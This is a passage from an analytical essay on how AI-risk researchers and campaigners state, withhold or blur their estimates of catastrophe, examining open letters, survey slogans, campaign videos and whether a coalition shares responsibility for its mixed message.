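Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano's research organisation, objected to the charge of bad faith itself. Once you treat someone's words as a calculated move, he argued, you can no longer take them at face value, and discussion becomes almost impossible. Neyman acknowledged that he wasn't neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Anyone who dismisses published estimates as tactical needs a better source for what people believe, and Leahy and Alfour could offer only their impression of conversations that nobody else can check.

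Evan Hubinger publicly stated something close to the belief they were looking for. He wrote that if he had a button that would stop all AGI progress for fifty years, he would press it. But he didn't think people should therefore call for a pause, because a generic one would probably be poor policy. He compared this to climate change, where he thought it had helped when scientists confirmed the danger, but had hurt when people pressed them to endorse shrinking the economy. Wishing for one thing and recommending another isn't insincere if the speaker mentions both.

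Eli Tyre, who had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating grants, gave the accusers better support. Tyre thought many of these people said true things but left out others that would sound too extreme. For example, they would argue for regulation by pointing to bioweapons and not mention that they also feared an AI takeover. Tyre also guessed that many would understate the risk of takeover even if asked directly, which would be more damaging than leaving it out, but admitted to having "no specific evidence of that".

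Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed a public example. At a Senate hearing, Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, replied "I don't know" to a question about catastrophic risks from AI. Arthur Conmy objected that the senator had been asking about timing. Ben Pace checked the recording and reported that the senator had used the word "apocalyptic", that two other witnesses had played the possibility down, and that Matheny had avoided the subject. Pace called this hiding rather than lying, and Conmy largely came to agree. But nobody in the thread knew Matheny's private estimate. Tyre had inferred it from what someone with Matheny's career would be expected to think. The best public example therefore shows withholding at most, and even that depends on a guess about Matheny's estimate.

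The commenter Max H favoured an immediate stop to AI development but thought few of the people involved were hiding their real estimates. In Max H's experience, even very bright researchers were often just confused. Those researchers would belong in the table's last row, along with the many survey respondents who called their own estimates unstable.

### Soares on courage

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, dropped the word "lying" and complained instead of cowardice, meaning a failure to say plainly what one thinks the problem is. He described a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years.

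Soares considered it cowardly for someone who thinks the danger from AI is substantial to tell people that even a very small chance would be worth their attention. He believed that people who retreat to this argument do a lot of damage. A commenter agreed that readers of articles critical of effective altruism very often think its case for AI safety rests on a low probability, and resent it as a kind of trick.

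Soares, the president of MIRI, also came close to accusing speakers of switching between low and high estimates of the risk. He disliked the phrase "help mitigate extreme risks" because it lets a speaker treat the risks as "tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday". This is a concession to the critics, but he was objecting to wording that would make switching easy, and he didn't name anyone who had used it that way.

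The comments are useful evidence because the post practically invited moderates to confess. One commenter strongly agreed that people should share their concerns without shame, but wrote of the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it, "I don't believe that position." This commenter thought people should work out which position they do have the courage to defend, and then defend it. Another hadn't read Soares's book and doubted its title, but agreed that people should be honest. A third, speaking "from the 25% perspective", said they could not honestly announce that AI development should simply stop, because in many possible futures a movement to stop it makes matters worse. They compared this to Iranian leftists confidently arguing that the Shah's regime should end.

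Professing near-certainty in that discussion would have done these people little harm and might have earned them some praise for courage. Instead they said they disagreed, which suggests that they really do. But someone who was hiding near-certainty to protect a government job would probably not have joined the discussion.

Others did admit to holding back. The commenter with the 25 percent perspective had sometimes failed to mention the obvious wish that people wouldn't build the thing. One of the forum's curators regretted having been too cautious about sharing personal views. Another participant, who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, recalled considerable behind-the-scenes resistance to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI". These are first-hand accounts, and I see no reason to doubt them. They describe milder emphasis and some withholding, but none describes giving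 a false figure.

The participants disagreed about why people hold back. Soares suspected that people torn between 25 and 90 percent end up sounding unsure about everything, even the recklessness of the whole enterprise, which they are quite confident about. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris didn't know anyone who spoke hesitantly to officials for that reason. Another participant guessed that speakers mainly worry about seeming unpalatable, which would make the hesitation tactical rather than the result of having no settled number. Neither explanation requires anyone to state a false estimate.

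### When the honest message is also the better publicity

In his September 2025 *Book Review* of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, Scott Alexander thought that both camps were sincere. He wrote that neither side wants to adjust its message for public relations, but both, "coincidentally, think that their message is better PR". The moderates expect caution to keep academics, companies and governments willing to talk to them. MIRI expects the public to be tired of evasive language and ready to respond to a clear warning. Alexander is a moderate on good terms with AI companies, so he is not neutral, but as a grantmaker he had also questioned MIRI about its approach.

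It is hard to check whether a moderate's estimate is sincere, because someone who believes the risk is 10 percent and someone who says so only because that figure is most likely to persuade a senator will give the same number. Statements that speakers would expect to hurt them are better evidence of what they believe. Christiano's "50-50 chance of doom" is one example, because a moderate who was shading estimates to look respectable would hardly have said it on a podcast.

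By 2026 the argument had moved from whether speakers misstated their beliefs to what they emphasised. Bensinger criticised Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had said when asked in an onstage interview that there was a 25 percent chance "things go really, really badly". Bensinger doubted that anyone outside the field would know what that meant. Amodei was sometimes strikingly candid on podcasts, but he told lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks". Bensinger wanted to judge Anthropic by its average statement, giving more weight to its most prominent ones.

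Alexander had defended Amodei and others by saying that they "genuinely believe something different from you". That rebuts a charge of lying but doesn't address Bensinger's complaint. If Amodei sincerely puts the risk at 25 percent, but few people hear that estimate and everyone hears his many milder statements, the public will be left with a lower figure in mind. His audience could therefore get a mixed message even though he has only one estimate.

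Critics can also mistake a milder view for complacency. Bensinger took a short review of MIRI's book by the philosopher William MacAskill to mean that MacAskill wasn't too worried. Shlegeris pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", and thought MacAskill's estimate was perhaps 5 percent. Bensinger thanked him for the correction. Shlegeris added that people at MIRI often take "this will probably be fine because of Y" to mean that Y guarantees safety. A listener who makes that mistake and later learns that the speaker is worried may conclude that the speaker had been hiding it.

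### What evidence could decide the matter

The most direct test would be to ask a large group of AI safety researchers for their estimates and have a randomly chosen half sign their answers. If moderates lower their figures in public, the unsigned estimates should be higher. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest is Bensinger's 2021 survey, which reported answers without names. Few respondents said they were near-certain of catastrophe, although any who secretly were had a good opportunity to tell a sympathetic MIRI employee.

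That survey can't rule out smaller adjustments, such as someone who believes the risk is 30 percent saying 10 percent in public. The named reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave much lower estimates, but they were different people answering a narrower question. The near-certain group's stated estimates should be checked too. Three of the five MIRI employees who answered in 2021 were well below the figure MIRI now states. They may have grown more pessimistic since, or colleagues with higher estimates may speak for the organisation, but five people are too few to tell which.

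Private letters or recordings would be better still, if they could be compared with what the same person said in public that month. Hinton comes closest among well-known people, but he explained the difference between his two numbers himself. Soares reported that members of Congress who praised his book in private would not endorse it publicly, which shows how strong the pressure to keep quiet can be, though politicians are mostly the campaigners' audience. So the third step holds up reasonably well for the estimates people have published, but there is good evidence that some people leave their estimates out or talk about something milder.

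Careers and grants are harder to fake than a stated estimate, but also harder to interpret. One commenter under Soares's post works on making AI more capable at Anthropic because they believe this lowers the overall risk, though they see about a 25 percent chance that it is a horrible mistake. Hubinger, who would press the button, works at the same company. We can't infer much about either person's P(doom) from their job, because people with the same estimate disagree about where they can do the most good.

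Funding is somewhat more informative. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked readers to check his view that Open Philanthropy had badly wrong estimates of when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He called them "invalidly arrived-at beliefs" and thought they had controlled its funding. He was accusing Open Philanthropy of being wrong, not of pretending. If even a critic this harsh thinks the low estimates guided its funding, Open Philanthropy probably believed them.

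Keeping a low profile is weaker evidence of someone's real estimate. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing about Open Philanthropy's grants, argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks comes from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years rather than from "splashy public communications". A grantmaker who believes this has reason to keep a low profile whether they put the risk at 10 percent or 50 percent, so an outsider can't infer their estimate from the low profile.

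## What happens when people with different estimates share the same sentences

Even people who report their estimates honestly sometimes have to share a text. An open letter has one wording for all its signatories, and a campaign video has room for perhaps two numbers. So people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent sign, quote and praise the same sentences as people who put it at 95 percent, and a newspaper reader who sees one of those sentences can't tell which estimate the speaker holds.

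### Agreeing without settling why

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how judges who disagree about fundamental questions still decide cases together by agreeing on a result and leaving out the deepest reasons for it. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, two people can agree to protect a rare frog without first settling why, even if one loves wild things for their own sake and the other hopes to find a medicine in its skin.

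Sunstein also discussed the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. He called these agreements incompletely specified. The drafters of a constitution, for example, can all vote for freedom of speech and later argue over whether it covers pornography. Both kinds of agreement occur among people who worry about AI. Some agree on a law that a government can pass, though for different reasons. Others agree only that the danger is serious, and may want the government to do opposite things.

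In 1984 Eric Eisenberg, who studies communication in organisations, gave the name "strategic ambiguity" to the deliberate use of wording that people can interpret in several ways. If a hospital adopts the motto "patients come first", the surgeons may expect new operating theatres and the finance office may expect shorter stays, and both will feel that management is on their side. Eisenberg thought this could be useful because it holds a group together while its members keep their own views. He noted that it also lets leaders deny a particular interpretation later. Unlike the people in Sunstein's example, who know that they disagree about frogs, the surgeons may not find out what the finance office meant until they see the budget.

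### What each estimate can justify

A simple calculation helps show when shared wording is harmless and when it is misleading. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of catastrophe. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, it removes 5 percentage points of risk, and for someone at 95 percent, it removes 47.5. Any harm the measure does can be counted in the same points, so that 2 points of harm is as bad as a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If the measure does 2 points of harm, both people should support it, but if it does 20, only the second should.

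Halving a risk of *p* is worthwhile if *p*/2 is greater than the downside. A downside of 2 percentage points is therefore acceptable only to someone who estimates the risk at above 4 percent, and a downside of 20 points only to someone who estimates it at above 40 percent.

| Estimate of the risk | Value of halving it | Worth 2 points? | Worth 20 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 points | No | No |
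| 10% | 5 points | Yes | No |
| 50% | 25 points | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | 47.5 points | Yes | Yes |

People with different estimates can safely sign the same sentence if its recommendation follows from every signatory's estimate. If it follows from only some of the estimates, the sentence misleads readers, because they will count every signature as support for the recommendation.

People who worry about AI have disagreed about how often this matters. In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant found it "very weird" to imagine that anyone's views on governing AI could depend on whether the risk was 10 or 90 percent. Another, whose own estimate was about 5 percent, thought that whether the risk was 5 or 50 percent made little difference to policy. They are right about measures with few downsides. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed measures with larger downsides in a comment on Tabarrok's *AI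 Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). He wrote that people who put the risk at about 10 percent had until recently been "natural allies" of those who put it above 80. But he thought the regulation that the second group considered sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe.

Ngo's comment also points to a weakness in the table, which is calculated as if everyone agreed about how much harm a measure does and how well it works. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, and Daniel Kokotajlo tried to put numbers on both in the same discussion. About 0.7 percent of people die in an ordinary year. If advanced AI would have saved all of them, a one-year delay means that 0.7 percent of people die who would otherwise have lived, counting only those already alive. For someone who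 puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, a one-year pause is then worthwhile if it removes at least 7 percent of that risk, while for someone who puts it at 80 percent, removing about 0.9 percent is enough.

Kokotajlo expected a pause at the right moment to improve humanity's chances by at least ten percentage points. Barnett could hardly agree, since his estimate of the risk was not much higher than 10 percent and a gain of that size would have removed nearly all of it. He found it plausible that a pause could pass the 0.7-point threshold, but he was sceptical of the ways people said it would help. So the two might have signed the same call for a one-year pause, though probably not for a ten-year one. Another commenter sensibly concluded that people should choose allies who want the same policies, whether or not they all belong to the camp that considers the risk "a big deal".

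### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. It reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, told Fortune readers that this was the full text. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it.

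People with different estimates signed the same statement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson signed, and a forum participant that spring recalled his estimate as about 3 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed and later gave a figure of 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, whose public estimate is 10 to 20 percent and whose private figure is more than 50 percent, also signed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has said 70 percent, was happy to sign. He later called it "a very good sentence" in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, his history of such statements.

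A reader could correctly infer that all four consider extinction a real enough possibility to plan for, but not that all four think it likely. Mowshowitz does, Hinton arguably does, and the other two do not.

Nobody had to misrepresent an estimate to sign, and the sentence easily passes the cost test because a "priority" with no specific measure attached costs very little. Even at 3 percent, halving the risk would reduce it by 1.5 percentage points, which would justify a good deal of research and safety testing. But the sentence passes by leaving open whether to take more expensive measures. It is what Sunstein calls an incompletely specified agreement, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it and continue building more powerful systems.

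Problems arise when someone uses the signatures to support a stronger claim. MIRI's introductory document, *The Problem*, argues that laboratories are building technology "likely to cause human extinction" and points out that the three most cited living AI scientists signed the 2023 statement. A hurried reader might conclude that all three think extinction likely. But the document immediately quotes Hinton's advice to governments, in which the figure is 10 percent, so an attentive reader can see the difference.

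Critics make a similar mistake in the other direction. Two months before the one-sentence statement, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz declined to sign it. He complains that opponents have still used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted that pause. Someone who signed only the one-sentence statement is therefore treated as having supported the pause too.

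### The call for a prohibition in October 2025

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a more demanding statement, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 32,000 people had signed when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported over 50,000. The signatories included Hinton, Steve Bannon, former national security adviser Susan Rice and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, one of the Pope's advisers on AI.

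Nate Soares of MIRI also signed. He would have written a different statement, but didn't want small differences to keep him from supporting this one. An incompletely theorized agreement is meant to let people sign despite such differences.

Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) that he invited the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies to sign and that none did. He took this as evidence of two camps, one that wants to race to superintelligence safely and one that doesn't want to race at all. Both camps had signed in 2023. A commenter welcomed the split as the end of a "conflationary alliance", an alliance that holds together only because its members use the same words for different things.

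The new wording was still ambiguous. People who read the same few lines came away with very different ideas of what those lines would require.

| Reader | What they thought it would mean | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, AI researcher | Adequate safety measures, and no ban "in the usual sense" | Signed |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Nobody may build something that might plausibly be a superintelligence under present conditions | Signed |
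| Boaz Barak, OpenAI | A vague basis for laws, which would drive development into secrecy | Declined |
| Dean Ball, policy analyst | A global authority with enormous power, and an obstacle to existing research | Objected |
| Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser | Stopping AI | Objected |

Russell's comment comes from The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, Barak's comes from the discussion of Tegmark's post, and the other objections come from Mowshowitz's account.

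Whether the statement passes the cost test depends on which row of the table is right. Russell's version might cost 2 points, in which case someone whose estimate is 10 percent should sign. If Ball is right about the global authority, the cost could easily be 20 points or more, and only people with estimates above 40 percent should sign. Mowshowitz argued that the cost would be low for now. Many of the loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence in the next few years, and if they are right, a prohibition would hardly affect anyone's work during that time.

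This helps to explain why an OpenAI employee could write in another forum discussion that the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny, yet say they would "happily support" a preemptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. The same person opposed any ban or pause on AI in general because it would deprive people of benefits. Amodei, whose estimate is 25 percent, didn't sign Tegmark's statement. Anyone who used signatures to sort people into high and low estimates would misclassify both of them.

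Some people withheld their signatures for reasons that had little to do with the risk or the downsides of a ban. Someone at a leading AI company told Tegmark he would sign if he weren't afraid it would hurt his career. Tegmark offered to collect promises from employees to sign once five or ten colleagues had done so. Barak replied that nobody at OpenAI should feel intimidated and that he didn't believe signing would harm anyone there. Other participants pointed out that he couldn't speak for future employers.

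Another commenter had signed in 2023 and would happily have signed the first condition of the new statement, but not the second. The commenter thought public support was a poor test of a technology, because people had once opposed smallpox vaccines and seat belts.

Ball objected mainly to the first condition. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply been that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he couldn't see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until somebody had shown the technology to be safe. Kokotajlo, who had signed, was surprised. He imagined that the drafters had added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too, but the conditions, which were probably meant to win over moderates like him, still gave him something new to object to.

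Tegmark defended the lack of detail by arguing that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anyone had legally defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to put into practice. The analogy supports starting with a principle, but those campaigners had a fairly good idea of what a factory without children would look like. The signatories of 2025 don't seem to agree on what AI companies would still be allowed to do.

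*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* makes a more careful case for a separate statement, aimed at safety researchers. It accepts that one sentence with ambiguous words is a bad tool for thinking, but argues that the statement is meant to let the public know that many experts want a ban, and that the experts can explain their reservations elsewhere. The organisers did not want anyone to sign something they thought false. This is a reasonable defence of Sunstein's kind of agreement, provided that the experts agree about the ban. Its weakness is that the sentence may reach millions of people and the reservations perhaps a few hundred. One commenter suggested asking researchers what they would be willing to sign before drafting anything, and believed that this was how the 2023 statement had attracted so many names.

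A third statement came close to following that advice. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. A late-July copy of the signatory list, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes Barak and Ball, who had both rejected the 2025 wording, along with Amodei, Joseph Carlsmith and Evan Hubinger. Ball was working at OpenAI by then. Of the 1,134 signatories in that copy, 267 signed anonymously.

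The cost test gives a plausible reason for the change. Having the tools to slow AI down requires much less sacrifice than slowing it down, so the request makes sense whether someone estimates the risk at 5 percent or 50. Signing it does not commit anyone to using the tools. A headline saying that a thousand AI employees want to slow AI down would misrepresent a request that suits nearly every estimate as one that suits only some.

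### "Half of AI researchers"

People with different estimates can share a slogan without signing anything. In the spring of 2023, a popular one was that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, used it in a widely watched talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". In a New York Times essay that March, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 percent.

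The figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. One question asked how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Only about one in five of the survey's roughly 740 respondents answered it. Their median answer was 10 percent, so half the answers were at least that high. The essay kept the words about disempowerment, but the talk mentioned only extinction.

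AI Impacts had asked a different random group a broader question, about future AI advances causing the same outcomes in any way. Losing control is only one of those ways, so the answers should have been at least as high, but the median was lower, at 5 percent. The discrepancy may be noise, or the more specific story may have been easier to imagine. A speaker who picked the broader question would have had to say that half of the researchers saw at least a 5 percent chance, which is also what Scientific American reported from the survey that followed. The original slogan still has some support, because between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in the later survey, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

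For most purposes, the choice between 5 and 10 percent matters less than the choice of measure. Halving the risk removes 2.5 percentage points at the lower estimate and 5 at the higher. A measure that does this is worthwhile at either estimate if its downsides are as bad as 2 points of risk, only at the higher estimate if they are as bad as 3, and at neither if they are as bad as 20. Anyone who uses the slogan to argue for a measure with downsides that large needs either a higher estimate or a much more effective measure.

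The comparison with a plane makes the survey's 10 percent estimate seem better supported than it is. Engineers who build a plane have tested its parts and studied earlier crashes. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted that most people who answer such surveys carry out "a careful risk analysis", and noted that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. Their reasons for concern still matter, but the 10 percent shouldn't be read as the result of similar testing.

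The slogan also leaves out the speaker's own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 95 percent can use it to grant a lower figure for the sake of argument, and someone at 10 percent can use it to report a view they share. The audience hears the same words from both and will probably assume that both put the risk at about 10 percent.

### The truck in Parliament Square

A campaign can also use the words of people who never joined it. In October 2023 a group called Control AI sent a truck around Parliament Square in London to campaign against responsible scaling policies, which it considered too weak to restrain AI companies. A video on the truck showed Paul Christiano giving his 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover and his overall 50 percent chance of doom. It also showed Sam Altman describing the bad case as "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck carried the slogan "Responsible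 Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control".

Christiano favoured responsible scaling policies and had worked on them. In a post that month, he agreed that a lasting, worldwide and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further, but he thought good scaling policies could achieve most of the benefit.

His position shows why an estimate of the risk can't settle the choice between two measures. Suppose someone at 50 percent believes that scaling policies would bring the risk down to 20 percent and that a worldwide pause would bring it down to 10. Compared with doing nothing, the pause is worth 40 points. Compared with scaling policies, it is worth only 10. If it also costs 20 points more than they do, this person should prefer the scaling policies, even with a P(doom) that would alarm anyone in Parliament Square. (These figures are only an illustration and not Christiano's.)

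Christiano's colleague Eric Neyman wrote in the discussion of Leahy and Alfour's post that he thought the video was about 85 percent likely to be at least partly an attack on Christiano. Even if it wasn't, he wrote, the campaign should have asked for Christiano's consent, because passers-by might see it as an attack. Control AI's website didn't name anyone responsible at first, but later identified Andrea Miotti, who worked at Leahy's company Conjecture, as the campaign's director.

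Oliver Habryka objected less. The video seemed to him like an ordinary news clip that used Christiano as a credible source for a probability, and he thought the quotations were accurate representations of people's views. But it bothered him that viewers might assume the people quoted also agreed with the rest of the campaign's website.

Habryka's reservation is more serious than his defence suggests. Passers-by had no way of knowing that Christiano, the man in the video, supported the policy condemned on the back of the truck. Quoting him accurately only made it more convincing that he agreed with the campaign. The campaign could have avoided this, without making his figures any less frightening, by adding a line on the screen saying that he disagreed with it about scaling policies.

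### Praise from readers who doubt the thesis

Readers tend to assume that people who endorse a book agree with its argument. Several former officials who praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were careful not to imply this. Soares reproduces their comments in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, as a promising sign that national security professionals are taking the subject seriously.

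Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction". He allowed that this might be a failure of his imagination, and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended the book as a compelling account of risks that highly advanced AI "could pose". R. P. Eddy, a former director on the National Security Council, called it a warning and demanded guardrails, but said he would "keep betting on humanity". Jon Wolfsthal, who advised President Obama on nuclear weapons, went much further and found a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity.

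Of the four distinguished people who commented on the book, only Wolfsthal comes close to endorsing the view that everyone will die, though a reader who sees only the names will think all four expect it. Shanahan doubts it, and the other two comments are compatible with almost any estimate that isn't negligible. Shanahan's comment is the most useful because he states both his disagreement and his recommendation. He wants "prudent steps" against worst-case outcomes, and someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could want the same. The book calls for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but Shanahan promised only to take its proposals seriously.

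Soares deserves credit for printing the doubt in full, particularly on a page where he urges people to stop softening what they believe about AI. Anyone who later shortens the list to "endorsed by generals and a Nobel laureate" will leave out what Shanahan thinks.

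## Whether a coalition is responsible for its mixed message

The fifth step of the heterogeneity reply is that nobody is responsible for the contradiction, because a critic can't hold one speaker to another speaker's estimate. People who worry about AI have not always acted as if they believed this. They were arguing about which of them had to correct which others years before newspapers began covering P(doom).

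### Two early disputes

In a 2013 LessWrong discussion of the post *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Holden Karnofsky remarked that many readers seemed to think arguments like Pascal's mugging were enough to justify a donation. Yudkowsky asked who they were. He had told people who worry about existential risk not to argue from low probabilities of large impacts. He thought it "logically rude" to claim that a probability can be as small as you like, because evidence then can't change the conclusion.

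Another participant brought up a recorded talk by one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, along with a figure of 1 in 2,000. Before watching it, Yudkowsky promised to distance MIRI from the talk's argument if it offered no better chance than that of saving the world. He then went through the video and found four estimates: 80 percent that AI eventually arrives, 80 percent that AI without safeguards would kill us, 40 percent that people manage to build safeguards, and 30 percent that current work is the reason they manage it. Multiplying them gives

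0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.077

or a little over 7 percent. Yudkowsky didn't necessarily agree with the result, but he noted that sane people found internet companies at such odds. The other participant conceded that the 1 in 2,000 came from an online discussion and not from the talk, but still thought 30 percent was far too high for the chance that one donor's choice of organisation decides whether humanity survives.

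Yudkowsky's promise is hard to reconcile with the fifth step. He accepted that MIRI might have to answer for a colleague's bad argument, even though he had never made it and had publicly rejected it. He also checked before disowning anything, so he didn't rebuke the colleague for something she hadn't said. But he took no responsibility for LessWrong readers who found Pascal's mugging persuasive, and it isn't obvious that he should have.

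The second dispute took place in December 2015, in the comments on Rob Wiblin's post arguing that work on AI safety need not be a Pascal's mugging. One commenter read the post as an attempt to move the whole public debate away from arguments about tiny probabilities of gigantic benefits. The commenter thought this would be difficult because people kept citing Nick Bostrom as the respectable academic who gave the subject a solid basis, and Bostrom was known for such an argument. Wiblin and others would therefore "have to keep politely telling people" that their case was stronger than the one their most prominent academic supporter relied on.

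Wiblin answered that people who reject the weakest argument should look at the strongest one before rejecting the work. Another commenter objected that any group can put forward a main argument, hear a good reply to it, and then complain that the reply doesn't address its other arguments. The commenter could see why such replies annoyed people who had never put much weight on the main argument, but had mostly heard arguments like Bostrom's for reducing existential risk.

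"Have to" can express either a practical necessity or a duty here. Wiblin had to keep explaining his case if he wanted the public to understand it, just as someone with an unusual surname has to keep spelling it. This is only a practical necessity, and nobody wrongs the public by giving up. The fifth step is in doubt only if campaigners owe their audience a correction.

### An argument for shared responsibility

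Suppose the restaurants on one street pay together for a poster that promises dinner until midnight, although half of them close at nine. Each restaurant posts its correct hours on its own door. A visitor who arrives at ten and finds the door locked can reasonably complain. Telling the visitor to read the door would be a poor answer, because the restaurant helped pay for the poster.

The same complaint about AI campaigners, set out as an argument, has five premises:

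1. They benefit from one another's messages.
2. They can foresee that the mixture will confuse people.
3. They could reduce the confusion cheaply.
4. They don't.
5. People who benefit from a confusion, foresee it, and could cheaply reduce it but don't, share responsibility for it.

If all five are true, campaigners share responsibility for the mixed message even though none of them has contradicted himself.

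There is some evidence for the first premise on both sides. Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, argued that the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have been much less effective under a timid title, because readers take notice when respected people endorse a book with that name. Some of those people were careful not to endorse the title's claim, so MIRI gains from seeming closer to their views than it is. Moderates can gain too. Raemon, in *The title is reasonable* (2025), compared the two sides to good cop and bad cop, or to Martin Luther King and Malcolm X. While Yudkowsky demands a complete shutdown, someone else can say that they aren't sure about him but would like serious international coordination.

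But not everyone benefits. Scott Alexander often hears from people who took AI risk seriously because of something he wrote, after MIRI had put them off. If he is right about why, he loses readers because of MIRI's message. And benefiting from what someone else says isn't wrong in itself. An umbrella seller who profits from a gloomy weather forecast isn't responsible for it, unless he displays it in his window knowing that it is wrong. The first premise therefore applies best to people who make use of the confusion, for instance by citing a list of signatures as support for more than the signatories agreed to.

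The second premise is easier to establish, at least for people who do this professionally. The 2015 commenter predicted the problem explicitly. In the discussion of Raemon's post, another participant described adjusting their arguments to the audience. Among people who think AI is simply cool, they argue that the technology is insanely dangerous, and mention the chance of things turning out well mainly to avoid being dismissed as a "99.999% doomer". On LessWrong, they argue that even shoddy approaches have much more than a 1 percent chance of working, and take for granted that stopping is desirable. This practice is honest and common, but someone who does it knows that an outsider who heard only one of the conversations would get the wrong idea.

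A retired engineer who signs an open letter and gives one interview to a local paper is in a different position, because the engineer may not know that MIRI exists. Foreseeing that someone will misunderstand isn't enough to make a person responsible either, since everyone who publishes can foresee that.

### What a correction costs

The third premise requires people to control only their own words, so it is compatible with the usual objection that nobody controls a movement. Toby Ord can't stop Yudkowsky from saying that everyone will die, and Yudkowsky can't stop an enthusiast at a conference from multiplying by 10^52. But a few words from one person can help a good deal. When Bensinger misread William MacAskill's short review of MIRI's book as complacent, he said he would have felt far more positive about it if MacAskill had added one sentence in favour of being able to slow AI development,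 assuming he agreed with it.

Buck Shlegeris didn't think MacAskill had been evasive. The book's authors chose to centre it on a very strong claim, and a reviewer may reasonably respond to that claim. Shlegeris was right that MacAskill had no obligation to list everything he agreed with. But adding a sentence about where he agreed would have taken little effort, and if a professional in the field could misread the review, a newspaper reader certainly could.

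Disavowing other people is much more expensive than explaining yourself. Suppose that a movement has fifty prominent speakers with different estimates. If each of them had to dissociate himself publicly from each of the others, they would need

50 × 49 = 2,450

disavowals. If each simply gave his own estimate and what it covered, fifty statements would do, and the audience would learn more from them. A duty to state one's own view can therefore survive the objection that correction is too burdensome, while a general duty to disown everyone else can't.

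Constant disavowal also punishes dissent. If moderates had to denounce the near-certain group before anyone would listen to them, people who came to think catastrophe very likely would have good reason to keep quiet. According to Raemon, something like this had already happened when Yudkowsky and Soares toned down their message for about eight years because people told them they were bad at public relations. From their point of view, the result was a race that greatly increased the danger. Pressure not to criticize the near-certain group does similar harm. Raemon asked readers not to "awkwardly distance yourself" from the book over unimportant differences, though he added that he didn't fully stand by the wording. A commenter replied that it was important not to pressure people out of saying that the title's claim seemed unreasonable.

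Some defenders of the movement would go further and treat open disagreement as a sign of honesty. They have a point. So little is known about AI risk that it would be suspicious if everyone from Ord to Yudkowsky gave the same probability, just as a lawyer would suspect two witnesses of rehearsing if they described a car accident in exactly the same words. But readers can take disagreement as a sign of honesty only if they know that the estimates come from different people. A reader who learns from one article that "AI safety advocates" fear a small chance of disaster, and from another that they think it nearly certain, doesn't know that the advocates disagree with one another.

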